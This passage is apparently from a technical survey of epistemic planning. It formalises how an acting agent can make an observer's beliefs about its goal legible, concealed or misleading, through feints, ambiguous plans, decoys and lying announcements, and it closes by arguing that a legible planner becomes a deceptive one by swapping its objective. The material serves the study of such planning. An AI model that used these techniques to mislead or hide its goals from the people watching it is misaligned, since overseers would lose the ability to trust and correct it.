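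For the same reason, an actor can't use an ambiguous move to bring O back to doubt. Once O believes $g_A$, steps that suit both goals leave that belief unchanged, and a step that favours B makes O believe $g_B$ instead. The hall illustrates the limit that Belardinelli and Zhang proved for announcements that only raise doubt. For a Bayesian observer, by contrast, one piece of evidence for A and an equally strong one for B cancel out, and the posterior returns to 0.5.

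### What an agent expects and what it will later believe

Bolander and Grosinger use their two relations to separate an agent's present expectation about a future state from the belief it will have when that state arrives. In their example, a robot called Rob is watching a woman called Hanna, who is about to put sugar in her coffee. The dispenser actually contains salt. Rob considers the state that would follow if she tasted the contents. In that state Hanna can tell sugar from salt, so she will know that it is salt. Beforehand, though, she finds sugar more plausible. Bolander and Grosinger write this with a new operator, $E$, for expectation:

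$$E_h\,\text{sugar} \land K_h\,\text{salt}$$

The operator $E_i$ concerns the most plausible of all the worlds the agent can't rule out in advance, while $B_i$ concerns the most plausible among only the worlds it still won't be able to tell apart after seeing what happens.

An ordinary belief operator in front of an action could not replace $E_h$. Suppose Hanna is about to toss a coin that she thinks is biased towards heads. The formula $[\text{toss}]E_h\,\text{heads}$ is true because heads is the outcome she finds most plausible, but $B_h[\text{toss}]\text{heads}$ is false because it means she believes that every possible outcome of the toss is heads.

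Rob uses the distinction to decide when to speak. If Hanna has a false belief about the colour of a parked car, Rob doesn't need to correct it. If she is about to put salt in her coffee, Rob should tell her before she takes a sip, because afterwards she will know anyway. Bolander and Grosinger prove that a program can find a relevant announcement, or determine that none exists, in time polynomial in the size of the model.

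The same distinction applies to a feint in the hall. Suppose R goes right, then crosses over and stops at A in a way that lets O know its goal for certain. In the final state, $E_O g_B \land K_O g_A$ is true from the point of view of O just after the first move. O expects to find that the goal is B but will find out that it is A. R can thus plan for both the false expectation and its correction.

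Bolander and Grosinger's examples are about the outcomes of actions, such as how a coin lands or how coffee tastes. No agent in these examples infers another agent's goal. To apply their logic to goal inference, a modeller must still rank the candidate goals for every move, as in the table above.

### Calling a separate goal recogniser

The fourth repair leaves goal inference out of the logic and gives it to another program. *Beyond Static Assumptions* (2024) describes an epistemic planner that calls an external function whenever an action or goal condition contains a belief formula. The planner passes the function the formula and the sequence of states so far, and the function returns 1 if the formula is true, 0 if it is false and ½ if its truth is unknown. The paper uses this function to evaluate beliefs about things that change over time, but a goal recogniser could replace it, since goal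 recognition also depends on what has happened so far.

Persiani and Hellström's recogniser would be a natural candidate. It works from PDDL, a standard language for describing planning tasks, and represents different observers with functions that drop parts of the observed actions. The external function could call it and return 1 for $B_O g_A$ if the posterior for A was at least 0.9, and 0 otherwise. Whether going left in the hall satisfied $B_O g_A$ would then depend on $\beta$.

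The modeller no longer has to describe what each move means, but the recogniser needs the candidate goals, their prior probabilities, R's actions and their costs, and a value for $\beta$. The external function also needs a threshold at which a probability counts as a belief.

A threshold does not behave quite like the operator $B_O$. In the logic, an agent that believes two things also believes both together. Suppose there are ten equally likely goals and the threshold is 0.9. O would believe of each goal that it is not R's, while believing that one of them is. The planner could then accept a combination of beliefs that no set of worlds and arrows can represent without contradiction.

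The method could also be slow. Ramírez and Geffner's recogniser solves two planning problems for each candidate goal, so a search that tested 10,000 move sequences with two candidate goals might have to solve 40,000 of them.

### Recognising goals that concern beliefs

*Epistemic Plan Recognition* (Shvo, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) instead adds epistemic logic to probabilistic goal inference. The logic describes how each plan would affect people's beliefs, so the observer can recognise an actor whose goal is itself about beliefs.

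In one example, Alice wants to surprise Eve at a party, so she buys a cake, hides it in a dark bag and takes it there. Her goal is for the cake to be at the party without Eve believing that it is. To recognise this goal, the observer must reason about what Alice thinks Eve will believe when Eve sees the bag.

The observer also has to allow for Alice's mistakes. Shvo and colleagues call a plan "ill-formed" if it achieves the goal according to the actor but not according to the observer, as when Alice has the wrong address. They call a plan "incoherent" if it fails according to both, as when Alice buys the cake and throws it away. A helpful observer can correct Alice's address if her plan is ill-formed. If the plan seems incoherent, the observer may have misunderstood what she believes and should find out more, for example by asking her.

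A recognition problem consists of the observer's initial beliefs, a description of the actions as each agent understands them, a set of possible goals, and a sequence of observed actions and facts. Shvo and colleagues adapt Ramírez and Geffner's method to turn this problem into a series of epistemic planning problems. The markers that track observations now cover facts as well as actions, and for each possible goal an epistemic planner finds the two plans whose costs determine the goal's likelihood. Each plan for a goal $G$ has to make the actor believe $G$, written $B_{Act} G$, rather than achieve $G$ itself, so the method can recognise the goal of someone who has the wrong address.

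Shvo and colleagues tested the method with three existing epistemic planners, RP-MEP, MEPK and Efp. In the Grapevine problems, an agent moves between the rooms of a villa and shares secrets with the guests. In the Selective-Communication problems, people in neighbouring rooms can overhear what an agent says. Each problem had seven possible goals, and the observed actions came from an optimal plan for the true goal. The table gives the average time in seconds to solve a problem when the observer saw 40% of the actions.

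| Problem | Depth of nested belief | RP-MEP | MEPK | Efp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grapevine, 2 guests, 3 rooms | 1 | 2.92 | 0.13 | 11.91 |
| Grapevine, 2 guests, 3 rooms | 3 | 572.87 | 0.39 | 11.91 |
| Grapevine, 4 guests, 5 rooms | 1 | 584.86 | 54.43 | could not model |
| Grapevine, 4 guests, 5 rooms | 3 | 753.91 | 57.12 | could not model |
| Selective-Communication, 8 agents, 4 rooms | 1 | 75.98 | 0.48 | 395.21 |
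| Selective-Communication, 8 agents, 4 rooms | 3 | 925.08 | 14.21 | 395.21 |

MEPK was the fastest in every row, but it exceeded the 30-minute limit on the larger Grapevine problems when the observer saw every action. Whenever the planners finished, their answers agreed closely. The true goal was always among the most probable ones when the observer saw at least 40% of the actions, and in 85% to 100% of cases when it saw only 10%. A version of RP-MEP that accepts suboptimal plans was usually much faster, but it put the true goal at the top in only 32% to 88% of cases. Its plans were often far longer than necessary, which distorted the cost differences.

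These tests assumed an observer with complete and correct information. In a separate test, a wrong assumption about the actor's beliefs did far more harm than missing most of her actions. Eve needs help and walks towards where she thinks Alice is, but Alice has moved. Bob watches Eve and tries to work out where she is going. When Bob knew that Eve had the wrong location in mind, he gave her true destination the highest probability in 90% of 20 problems after seeing 10% of her actions, and in all of them after seeing 30%. When he wrongly thought that Eve knew where Alice was, his success rates were 10% and 15% at the same two points.

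The method is limited for R's purposes because it produces a probability for each goal but doesn't add these probabilities to the observer's beliefs in the logic. An actor planning for $B_O g_A$ would still need a way to turn these probabilities into a belief, such as the threshold in the fourth repair.

### Robots that don't know each other's destinations

*Implicitly Coordinated Multi-Agent Path Finding under Destination Uncertainty* (Nebel, Bolander and colleagues, 2019) studies cooperating robots that must reach their destinations without colliding. Each robot knows its own destination but has only a list of possible destinations for each of the others. The robots share a record of everyone's position and possible destinations. A movement changes only the positions. The list of a robot's possible destinations changes only when that robot announces that it has arrived, after which it may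 not move again. The robots therefore learn each other's destinations only from announcements, not from movements.

This makes their plans longer. In a 2018 example from Bolander and colleagues, two robots have to pass each other in a row of three cells with a fourth cell below the middle one. They need five moves if they know each other's destinations and seven if they don't. Deciding whether the robots have a plan within a given length also becomes harder. It is NP-complete when everyone knows the destinations and PSPACE-complete when they don't.

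Nebel's *Some Thoughts on Forward Induction in Multi-Agent-Path Finding Under Destination Uncertainty* proposes a way for robots to learn from movements as well. His example is a corridor of five cells with a side bay off the middle one. Robot S starts in cell 2 and is going to cell 4, but robot C thinks S may be going to cell 1 or 4. C starts in cell 4 and is going to cell 2, but S thinks C may be going to cell 2 or 5.

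S can move into the bay to let C past. But if C then goes to cell 2 and stops, C would block S's way to cell 1, which C still thinks may be where S is going. Under the original rules, neither robot can find a plan that is sure to work. Nebel points out that if S had been going to cell 1, it would have stepped there and announced its arrival. So when C sees S enter the bay, it can rule out cell 1 and go to cell 2.

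Nebel calls this inference "safe abduction". For each possible destination, the observer compares the shortest plan that begins with the observed moves with the shortest plan that doesn't. If the plan without those moves is shorter, the observer rules that destination out. This turns Ramírez and Geffner's comparison of plan costs into a yes-or-no test. The inference is safe only if every robot always follows a shortest plan, which the original framework did not require.

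In the hall, the test fails for the same reason as an expectation model with no allowance. After R goes left, O would rule out both goals, because the middle route is shorter to each. In the corridor, the detour into the bay is informative because, without it, S has no plan for reaching cell 4, and Nebel treats a missing plan as infinitely long.

Sometimes a robot can send the right signal only by staying where it is. The original framework can't represent this, because the robots act in no fixed order and the others can't tell whether a robot is pausing deliberately or just hasn't had its turn. Nebel suggests adding a visible "wait" action with its own cost. If a robot could already have set off for one of its possible destinations, waiting would waste a step, so the others can infer that it isn't going there. The signal works only if the other robots recognise it as one, so they all have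 to reason at the same level.

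## Writing legibility, concealment and misleading as belief goals

With a model of how O's beliefs change, R still needs a formula for the belief it wants to produce. If R's goal is A, the formulas are as follows:

| Aim | Formula | Read aloud |
|---|---|---|
| legibility | $B_O g_A$ | O believes that R's goal is A |
| concealment | $\neg B_O g_A \land \neg B_O \neg g_A$ | O doesn't believe that R's goal is A, and doesn't believe that it isn't |
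| misleading | $\neg g_B \land B_O g_B$ | R's goal isn't B, but O believes that it is |

R also has to reach its destination. If $at_A$ means "R is at A", R travels legibly to A by planning for $at_A \land B_O g_A$.

The formula for concealment needs both halves. The first half, $\neg B_O g_A$, is also true when O believes the goal is B, so a planner given only that half could "conceal" the goal by misleading O. Masters and Sardina's definition of dissimulation has this overlap between concealing and misleading.

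In the hall, O knows that R's goal is either A or B, so $B_O \neg g_A$ is equivalent to $B_O g_B$. As long as O's beliefs are consistent, exactly one of the three formulas is true at any moment. If there were a third candidate, C, O could believe that the goal isn't A but be undecided between B and C, and then none of the three formulas would be true.

Goals that require someone not to believe something are unusual in planning. *Knowledge-Based Programs as Plans* (2013) says a robot might have the goal of not knowing something because other agents may be watching. In the paper's setting, observers see everything the acting agent does and learns, so the agent can keep a fact from them only by not learning it. R can't hide its goal this way because it knows the goal from the start.

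### The same goals from R's point of view

R has to plan with what it believes about O, which puts $B_R$ in front of each formula. The planner that Klassen, Muise and McIlraith use in *Towards Human-Aware AI via Planning with Epistemic Preferences* requires this form. They define four kinds of belief formula, in which $\ell$ is any basic fact or its negation:

| Name | Formula, with R as the planning agent | Meaning, according to R |
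|---|---|---|
| truth | $B_R \ell \land B_R B_O \ell$ | O correctly believes $\ell$ |
| misconception | $B_R \neg\ell \land B_R B_O \ell$ | O wrongly believes $\ell$ |
| conscious | $B_R B_O \ell$ | O believes $\ell$, rightly or wrongly |
| oblivious | $B_R \neg B_O \neg \ell$ | O considers $\ell$ possible |

Legibility is "truth" with $\ell = g_A$, and misleading is "misconception" with $\ell = g_B$. Concealment uses "oblivious" twice, once with $\ell = g_A$ and once with $\ell = \neg g_A$, because O must consider both literals possible.

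The position of the negation matters. Suppose R has turned left without knowing whether O was watching. R doesn't believe that O believes $g_A$, so $\neg B_R B_O g_A$ is true. But R has no reason to think its goal is still hidden, so $B_R \neg B_O g_A$ is false. If a planner used $\neg B_R B_O g_A$ as the concealment goal, R could succeed just by not finding out what O had seen.

### Knowledge instead of belief

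Replacing $B_O$ with $K_O$ makes legibility harder to achieve and concealment easier. In the plausibility model of the hall, a move to the left makes O believe $g_A$, but O can't rule out $w_B$. So $B_O g_A$ is true while $K_O g_A$ is false. The knowledge version of concealment, $\neg K_O g_A \land \neg K_O \neg g_A$, is also true. The same move therefore satisfies the legibility goal if the modeller uses belief and the concealment goal if the modeller uses knowledge.

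Whether the goal should refer to O's knowledge or O's beliefs depends on how O will act. R can let O guess correctly if O acts only on proof, but R has to control what O believes if O acts on its best guess. Misleading can only be written as a belief goal, because nobody can know something false.

### Counting the goals that remain possible

*A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018) uses an observer between the logical and Bayesian ones. This observer keeps a set of possible world states without assigning them probabilities, and R controls how many candidate goals remain possible.

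Each action, together with the state it leads to, produces one observation, but different actions and states may produce the same one. In a blocks example, sensors register whether the robot lifted a block from the table or from another block, but not which block it was. After each observation $o$, the observer's set $b$ becomes

$$b' = \{\, s' : \text{some action } a \text{ leads from some } s \in b \text{ to } s', \text{ and } obs(a, s') = o \,\}$$

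A candidate goal remains possible if it holds in at least one state of the final set. A plan that reaches the true goal is $k$-ambiguous if it leaves at least $k$ candidates possible, and $j$-legible if it leaves at most $j$.

Both definitions translate into formulas. Let $d_G$ mean "goal $G$ has been achieved", let $G^*$ be the true goal, and let $S$ range over sets of candidates, of which there are $n$ in total:

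$$k\text{-ambiguous:}\quad d_{G^*} \land \bigvee_{|S| = k}\; \bigwedge_{G \in S} \neg K_O \neg d_G$$

$$j\text{-legible:}\quad d_{G^*} \land \bigvee_{|S| = n-j}\; \bigwedge_{G \in S} K_O \neg d_G$$

The first formula means that R has achieved its goal and there are $k$ candidates, none of which O knows to be unachieved. The second means that R has achieved its goal and there are $n - j$ candidates that O knows to be unachieved. The operator is $K_O$ because O always considers the actual state possible, so R can leave O undecided but can't mislead it.

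With two candidate goals that can't both hold, 2-ambiguity and 1-legibility are the knowledge versions of concealment and legibility, applied to what R has achieved. With more candidates, the numbers allow finer control. For example, a plan that leaves exactly three of ten goals possible is both 3-ambiguous and 3-legible.

This observer considers what R could have achieved, however inefficiently, and does no inverse planning. If O sees R at A, it rules out B, so no plan in the hall is 2-ambiguous while O can see everything. Suppose instead that O sees R's first move and then only hears R's footsteps, one per unit of cost, until R stops. If R takes the middle route and stops after four steps in all, it could be at either goal, so the plan is 2-ambiguous. If R goes left and stops after five steps, it can't be at B, which would take eight, so the plan is 1-legible.

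The order of actions can also affect what an observer can infer. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) describes a robot at a port whose supervisor knows the initial inventory. The supervisor later learns only that the robot has loaded a crate or that new cargo has arrived. If the robot loads the crate first, the supervisor can work out from the inventory which crate it was. If the new cargo arrives first, the supervisor can't, although the two plans are equally efficient.

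A robot can also influence what the observer notices. Kulkarni and colleagues demonstrated this with a physical robot that had to add sugar to a cup while a person thought it might add either sugar or salt. To hide the ingredient, the robot distracted the person by asking them to stir, then used an unlabelled container. To reveal it, the robot asked the person to pass the labelled sugar.

Ambiguity often takes extra actions. In one blocks problem, an ordinary planner needed six actions, while the 3-ambiguous plan had 12 because the robot kept moving other blocks after reaching its goal. Kulkarni and colleagues also tested 35 problems from three domains, each with five candidate goals. Keeping all five goals possible took the planner an average of 32 to 56 seconds, depending on the domain. Leaving at most three possible took 14 to 383 seconds, and four of these problems had no solution. Deciding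 whether a plan exists is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory required can grow exponentially with the size of the task. General epistemic planning is undecidable.

Sreedharan and colleagues derive a guarantee from these counts. If the goals are independent and equally likely, an adversary who observes a $k$-ambiguous plan can identify the true goal with probability at most $1/k$, and a friendly observer of a $j$-legible plan can identify it with probability at least $1/j$. Equal likelihood is a strong assumption. If three goals remain possible but one has probability 0.98, the plan is still 3-ambiguous, yet an observer who knows the probabilities will nearly always guess correctly.

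An adversary with a copy of R's planner could also run it for each candidate goal and see which one produces the observations the adversary received. As a defence, Sreedharan and colleagues have R choose one of the $k$ candidates at random and plan as if that were its real goal. R then follows a plan that reaches its real goal but produces the same observations as the first plan.

### Different goals for two observers

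A robot may want to inform a friend, F, and keep an adversary, X, in doubt. Its belief goal is then

$$B_F g_A \land \neg B_X g_A \land \neg B_X \neg g_A$$

No plan can achieve this if F and X start with the same beliefs, see the same things and reason the same way. Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2019), in *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously*, rely on differences in what the observers can sense and what they already know. One of their two methods uses integer programming to find the best plan with a fixed number of steps. The other searches for a plan that reaches chosen levels of obfuscation and legibility.

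Sreedharan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a truck that must deliver two particular packages out of four. Two of the packages are at one factory and two at another, so there are six possible pairs. The friend can tell which factory a package came from, while the adversary can't tell the packages apart at all. Their measure of success compares the number of candidate goals each observer still considers possible:

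$$\text{goal difference} = \frac{|\mathcal{G}_X| - |\mathcal{G}_F|}{n - 1}$$

If the truck takes both packages from the same factory, the friend knows the pair and the adversary still has six possibilities, so the score is 5/5 = 1. If it takes one from each, the friend still has four possibilities and the score is 2/5 = 0.4. The truck can score 1 only when its goal is two packages from the same factory.

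When observers have separate fields of view, R can also choose where to be seen. In one of Yammanuru and colleagues' tests, a decoy plan entered the adversary's field of view but left before the adversary changed its mind. The ambiguous plan stayed out of the adversary's view and hid the goal better.

### The same moves judged by probability

In the plausibility model, going left makes $B_O g_A$ true. After the same move, the Bayesian observer with $\beta = 1$ gives A a probability of 0.953, so R succeeds if it needs O to be at least 95% sure and fails if it needs 96%. Raising $\beta$ to 1.06 would meet the higher threshold. The logical planner needs no threshold, because the modeller has already settled what O believes by ranking $w_A$ above $w_B$.

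Possibility-based and probabilistic definitions disagree more about concealment. Suppose O thinks A is 99 times as likely as B. R has hidden its goal if concealment requires only that O considers both goals possible. But the entropy is 0.08 bits, compared with 1 bit when both goals are equally likely, so by that measure R has hidden almost nothing. O's posterior of 0.99 for A also passes a 0.95 threshold for legibility.

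A noisy-rational observer gives every move some probability whatever the goal, so no number of moves rules a goal out. If "possible" meant "has a probability above zero", every plan would count as concealing until R arrived. To get useful formulas from the posterior, the modeller might try defining belief as a probability above some threshold.

### Why a high probability isn't the same as belief

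Suppose R's goal is equally likely to be A, B or C, and O believes anything with a probability of at least 0.6. The probability that R's goal isn't A is 2/3, so O believes that it isn't A. For the same reason, O believes that it isn't B and that it isn't C, even though O is certain that it is one of the three.

As in the earlier example with ten goals, $B_O$ can't represent these beliefs without contradiction, because each belief removes a world and the three together leave O with no possible worlds. Under the threshold definition, a planner would also find that $g_A \land B_O \neg g_A$ is true before R has moved, so R would have misled O about A by doing nothing.

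The Lockean thesis is the idea that a sufficiently high probability justifies belief. The best-known puzzle it creates is the lottery paradox, in which each ticket in a large lottery will very probably lose, although one must win.

Flaminio, Godo and colleagues (2025), in *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change*, prove that a threshold above 0.5 avoids this problem exactly when there is a core set of possibilities that meets two conditions. The core must have the lowest total probability of any set that reaches the threshold, and each possibility in it must be more probable than everything outside the core combined. The agent then believes whatever holds throughout the core, just as an agent in an epistemic model believes whatever holds in all the worlds it considers possible.

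A horse race shows how much the choice of threshold matters. Van Eijck and Renne (2014), in *Belief as Willingness to Bet*, describe a bettor who gives three horses winning chances in the ratio 3:2:1. With a threshold of 0.8, horses 1 and 2 form a suitable core, because their combined probability of 5/6 is the lowest that reaches the threshold and each is more likely to win than horse 3. The bettor consistently believes that horse 3 will lose and is undecided between the other two. With a threshold of 0.6, the lowest total that reaches the threshold is 2/3, for horses 1 and 3, but they don't form a core because horse 3 is less likely to win than horse 2. The bettor then believes that horse 1 or 2 will win (5/6) and that horse 1 or 3 will win (2/3). Together these beliefs imply that horse 1 will win, but the bettor doesn't believe that, because its probability is only 1/2.

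If O distinguishes only two worlds, $w_A$ and $w_B$, any threshold above 0.5 keeps O's beliefs consistent. With $n$ equally likely goals, the threshold must be above $(n-1)/n$, and O then believes only what is certain. Since each action changes the posterior, a threshold that gives O consistent beliefs after one move may not do so after the next.

### Logics with degrees of belief

Probabilistic epistemic logics avoid the conflict by putting the probabilities into the formulas. Van Eijck and Renne's models add a probability $P(w)$ to each world. At world $w$, the agent's probability for a set of worlds $X$ depends on which worlds it can't distinguish from $w$, written $[w]$:

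$$P_w(X) = \frac{P(X \cap [w])}{P([w])}$$

The formulas can contain any linear inequality between probabilities. With $P_O$ for O's probabilities, a modeller can write each aim as follows, choosing the numbers to suit the task:

| Aim | Formula |
|---|---|
| legibility | $P_O(g_A) \geq 0.9$ |
| legibility by MacNally and colleagues' rule | $P_O(g_A) - P_O(g_B) \geq 0.5$ |
| concealment | $0.4 \leq P_O(g_A) \leq 0.6$ |
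| misleading | $\neg g_B \land P_O(g_B) \geq 0.9$ |

Entropy isn't linear, so the language can't express it directly. With two goals this hardly matters, because requiring a minimum entropy is the same as requiring each goal's probability to be within some range around 0.5.

Van Eijck and Renne define knowledge as a probability of 1 and belief as a probability above a threshold $c$. Knowledge then obeys the usual S5 rules, but an agent can believe two statements without believing their conjunction, as the horse race shows. They give a complete set of axioms for $c = 1/2$ and leave the problem open for higher thresholds.

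These logics can also describe actions. *Probabilistic Epistemic Updates on Algebras* (2016) studies a version of product update for models with probabilities. If the modeller gives the event "left" a probability of 0.265 in $w_A$ and 0.013 in $w_B$, multiplying O's prior by these likelihoods and rescaling reproduces O's posterior of 0.95. The modeller still has to get the two likelihoods from inverse planning.

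Wang (2026), in *A Dual-Threshold Probabilistic Knowing Value Logic*, covers several agents with an operator $K_i^\theta \varphi$, which means that agent $i$ gives $\varphi$ a probability of at least $\theta$. Combining beliefs then costs confidence:

$$K_i^\alpha(\varphi \to \psi) \to \big(K_i^\beta \varphi \to K_i^{\max\{0,\;\alpha+\beta-1\}} \psi\big)$$

For example, suppose O is 90% sure that if R went left, it is going to A, and 80% sure that R went left. O is then only guaranteed to be at least 70% sure that R is going to A. The ordinary operator $B_O$ does not represent this loss of certainty, because it lets O combine any number of beliefs without becoming less sure.

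The operator can also express R's uncertainty about O. Suppose R thinks there is a 0.8 probability that O uses $\beta = 1$ and a 0.2 probability that it uses $\beta = 0.25$. After R goes left, $K_R^{0.8} K_O^{0.95} g_A$ is true, meaning that R is at least 80% sure that O is at least 95% sure of A.

A second operator in Wang's logic describes an agent that has settled on one answer, right or wrong. The formula $Kv_i^\eta(t)$ means that agent $i$ gives exactly one value of $t$ a probability of at least $\eta$, where $\eta$ must be above 1/2 so that two values can't both qualify. Wang's example is an attacker trying to discover a private attribute, such as someone's disease. With $\eta = 0.6$, the attacker has settled on an answer if the values have probabilities of 0.62, 0.23 and 0.15, but not if they have probabilities of 0.42, 0.37 and 0.21.

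If $t$ is R's goal, the formula $\neg Kv_O^{0.6}(t)$ is useful for concealment when there are many candidate goals. It requires that O hasn't settled on any goal, whether right or wrong.

### When the belief has to hold

An ordinary planning goal applies only to the final state. This works when the observer receives all the observations after R has finished, as in *A Unified Framework*, but not when the observer watches R arrive. If O takes R's stopping at A as proof that A is R's goal, $B_O g_A$ is true at the end of every plan that reaches A. The legibility formula then adds nothing to the task, and no plan that reaches A can satisfy the concealment or misleading formula.

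To distinguish between R's routes, the formulas have to apply before R arrives. *Dynamic Epistemic Logic Games with Epistemic Temporal Goals* (2020) uses a language that combines knowledge with two operators for time. $X\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ holds at the next step, and $\varphi\, U\, \psi$ means that $\varphi$ holds until $\psi$ does. With belief in place of knowledge, each first move in the hall satisfies a different formula:

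| Aim | Formula | First move on the way to A |
|---|---|---|
| O believes A after the first move | $X B_O g_A$ | left |
| O stays undecided until R arrives | $(\neg B_O g_A \land \neg B_O \neg g_A)\; U\; at_A$ | middle |
| O believes B after the first move | $X B_O g_B$ | right |

Keeping O misled all the way to A is much harder than misleading it once. Sreedharan and colleagues describe a zone around each goal where that goal becomes the most probable. R can keep deceiving O only until it enters the zone around its true goal. The layout determines how long that takes. In a test by Yammanuru and colleagues with goals in opposite directions, the observer didn't switch to the true goal until almost the 30th time step.

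"O never learns that R's goal is A" is $\neg(\top\, U\, K_O g_A)$, where $\top$ is always true. If O has a perfect memory and R's goal doesn't change, a planner can check this in the final state alone, since O would still know $g_A$ if it had ever learned it. For "O never believes that R's goal is A", the planner has to check every step, because O might believe $g_A$ for a while and then change its mind.

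*Automata Techniques for Epistemic Protocol Synthesis* (2014) extends epistemic planning to temporal goals when the actions' preconditions concern only basic facts. *What you get is what you see* (2019) offers a simpler method for requirements such as crossing an area without being seen. It adds a true-or-false variable to the task, and an external function checks the requirement in every state. The planner rejects any plan that fails the check. R could use a similar variable, $m$, to record that O believed $g_B$ after the first move. The final-state goal $at_A \land m$ then describes a successful feint, even though O knows the truth by the end.

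Rewards at every step instead let a planner trade early success against late success. Persiani and Hellström give each step of a plan its own weight in the legibility score. Putting all the weight on the first step gives the probabilistic counterpart of $X B_O g_A$. Spreading the weight over several steps rewards a plan for each of those steps at which O is close to certain.

A planner that maximises such a reward may leave the observer in doubt. In a small maze that Lepers and colleagues tested, the agent showed itself in two visible cells and then went straight to its goal, although the observer still wasn't sure where it was going. The remaining doubt reduced the agent's reward by only one step's penalty, less than it would have lost by stopping to signal again. A planner required to achieve $B_O g_A$ before arrival would have had to keep signalling or find another route.

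### Required beliefs and preferred beliefs

A planner that can't satisfy every part of its goal returns no plan. If something blocked the right-hand route in the hall, a robot with the goal $at_A \land m$ would stay where it was, although it could still walk to A. Klassen and colleagues avoid this by separating the goals a plan must achieve from preferences about beliefs. Each preference is a formula $\psi_i$ with a weight $r_i$. Among the plans that achieve the goal, the best one has the highest total weight of preferences that are true in the final state:

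$$\max_{\pi} \sum_{i\,:\;\psi_i \text{ true after } \pi} r_i$$

For example, a robot may have to move an object to the kitchen and prefer that Bob knows where it is but Alice doesn't. A more general preference, for everyone to have true beliefs, would discourage a household robot from leaving people not knowing where things are after it rearranges the kitchen cupboards.

In the hall, $at_A$ could be the goal and $m$ a preference. Under this definition, R would go right regardless of the detour's cost, because only the preferences count towards the total. If the modeller also subtracted the cost of the journey, R would feint only if $m$ was worth more than 4, the extra cost of going right. R would signal by going left only if O's early belief in A was worth more than 1. The weights would then serve the same purpose as $\lambda$ in Miura and Zilberstein's combined reward.

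Klassen and colleagues translated such problems into ordinary planning tasks with costs and solved them with LAMA. In their two domains, Corridor and Grapevine, agents walk around and make announcements, which may be false. For the experiments, they generated a preference of one kind for nearly every combination of agent and literal and weighted all the preferences equally. The table gives the number of actions in each plan, with the number of satisfied preferences in brackets.

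| Problem | Preferences | No preferences | Truth | Misconception | Oblivious | Conscious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, 3 other agents | 6 | 5 | 6 (2) | 6 (1) | 6 (3) | 6 (3) |
| Grapevine, 4 other agents, 2 goal formulas | 32 | 4 | 11 (15) | 7 (11) | 5 (26) | 8 (16) |
| Grapevine, 8 other agents, 8 goal formulas | 128 | 7 | 32 (60) | 27 (52) | 13 (112) | 18 (28) |

At most half of the preferences for truth, misconception or conscious belief can be satisfied at once, because nobody can consistently believe both a statement and its negation. The four-agent Grapevine plan for truth satisfied 15 of a possible 16, but took 11 actions instead of 4.

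In all nine problems that Klassen and colleagues tested, the planner produced fewer false beliefs than true ones. This may be partly because Grapevine agents reject announcements that contradict what they already believe. The 30-second search limit also affected the results. In the largest problem, the plan for conscious belief satisfied only 28 preferences, although the plan for truth produced 60 beliefs that would have counted toward that goal.

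## Why the same actions serve transparency and deception

To plan what O will believe, R needs a model of the world and of O, a library of actions, and an objective. R uses the model and the library to predict what O will believe after each sequence of actions, and the objective to rank those sequences. Anyone who can build a legible planner can therefore build a deceptive one by replacing its objective.

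Let $b(h)$ be O's belief after seeing the sequence of moves $h$, and let $J$ score each sequence together with the belief it produces. The planner then looks for

$$h^* = \arg\max_h J(h, b(h))$$

O's belief depends only on what O has seen, not on R's reasons for moving, so the same function $b$ works for any $J$.

The objective can change in two ways. If R is going to A but now wants O to believe B, its first move in the hall changes from left to right. If R is now going to B but still wants O to believe A, it moves left as before.

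### Changing only the objective

In epistemic planning, the objective is the goal formula. In the plausibility model of the hall, replacing $X B_O g_A$ with $X B_O g_B$ makes R go right instead of left, while the events, arrows and rankings stay the same.

In the probabilistic setting, the objective is the reward, and Miura and Zilberstein's three belief rewards all use the same belief function. With two candidate goals, reversing a sign is enough. Since $P(B) = 1 - P(A)$, an actor that minimises O's probability for A also maximises its probability for B. *Deceptive Robot Motion* plans deceptive paths in this way, by minimising the probability of the actual goal over the whole path:

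$$\min_\xi \int P(G_{\text{actual}} \mid \xi_{0 \to t})\, dt$$

With three possible goals, the reversed sign no longer determines which false belief O forms. If R is going to A, an observer certain of B and one undecided between B and C both assign A a probability of zero. If R wants O to settle on B, it has to maximise the probability O assigns to B.

A planner that counts possible goals needs a similar change to switch from transparency to deception. Chakraborti and colleagues describe hiding a goal as the inverse of legibility. A legible plan minimises the number of goals that fit the observations, and an obfuscating plan maximises it.

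### Truthful and lying announcements

Announcements make the argument easier to check because their content is explicit. Suppose R tells O that the key is in the drawer, which we wrote as $k$. van Ditmarsch (2011), in *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders*, classifies such announcements by what the speaker believes:

| R's announcement of $k$ | Precondition | What a trusting O believes afterwards |
|---|---|---|
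| truthful | $B_R k$ | $k$ |
| lying | $B_R \neg k$ | $k$ |
| bluffing | $\neg B_R k \land \neg B_R \neg k$ | $k$ |

The preconditions differ, but the update to O's beliefs is the same. Suppose there are two worlds, one with the key in the drawer and one with it on the shelf. R knows which is actual, and O considers both possible. The announcement keeps both worlds but deletes O's arrows to any world in which R doesn't believe $k$. O's remaining arrows all lead to the drawer world, so O believes $k$. That belief is true if the key is in the drawer and false if it is on the shelf.

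The update must leave R's own arrows unchanged. If it also deleted R's arrows to the shelf world, a lying R would have no accessible worlds left and would believe everything, including its own lie.

van Ditmarsch, van Eijck and colleagues (2010), in *On the Logic of Lying*, prove a general result for public announcements by a speaker outside the model. Let $[!\varphi]\psi$ mean that $\psi$ holds after a truthful announcement of $\varphi$, and let $[\ddagger\varphi]\psi$ mean that $\psi$ holds after an announcement of $\varphi$ that may be true or a lie. Then

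$$[\ddagger\varphi]B_O\psi \leftrightarrow B_O[!\varphi]\psi$$

After the announcement, O believes $\psi$ exactly when O already believed that $\psi$ would hold after a truthful announcement of $\varphi$. This holds whether or not $\varphi$ is true.

The outcome can still depend on what O believed before. If O is already convinced that the drawer is empty, a credulous O accepts the announcement and ends up with contradictory beliefs, a sceptical O ignores it, and an O that revises its beliefs gives up its old belief. Van Ditmarsch models all three kinds of hearer.

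### Two conditions on the observer

R can mislead O this way only if O can come to believe something false. If the arrows initially meet the S5 conditions, an update that only deletes worlds can't produce a false belief.

The observers in Kulkarni and colleagues' planners have the same limit, so reversing the objective there can only leave them undecided.

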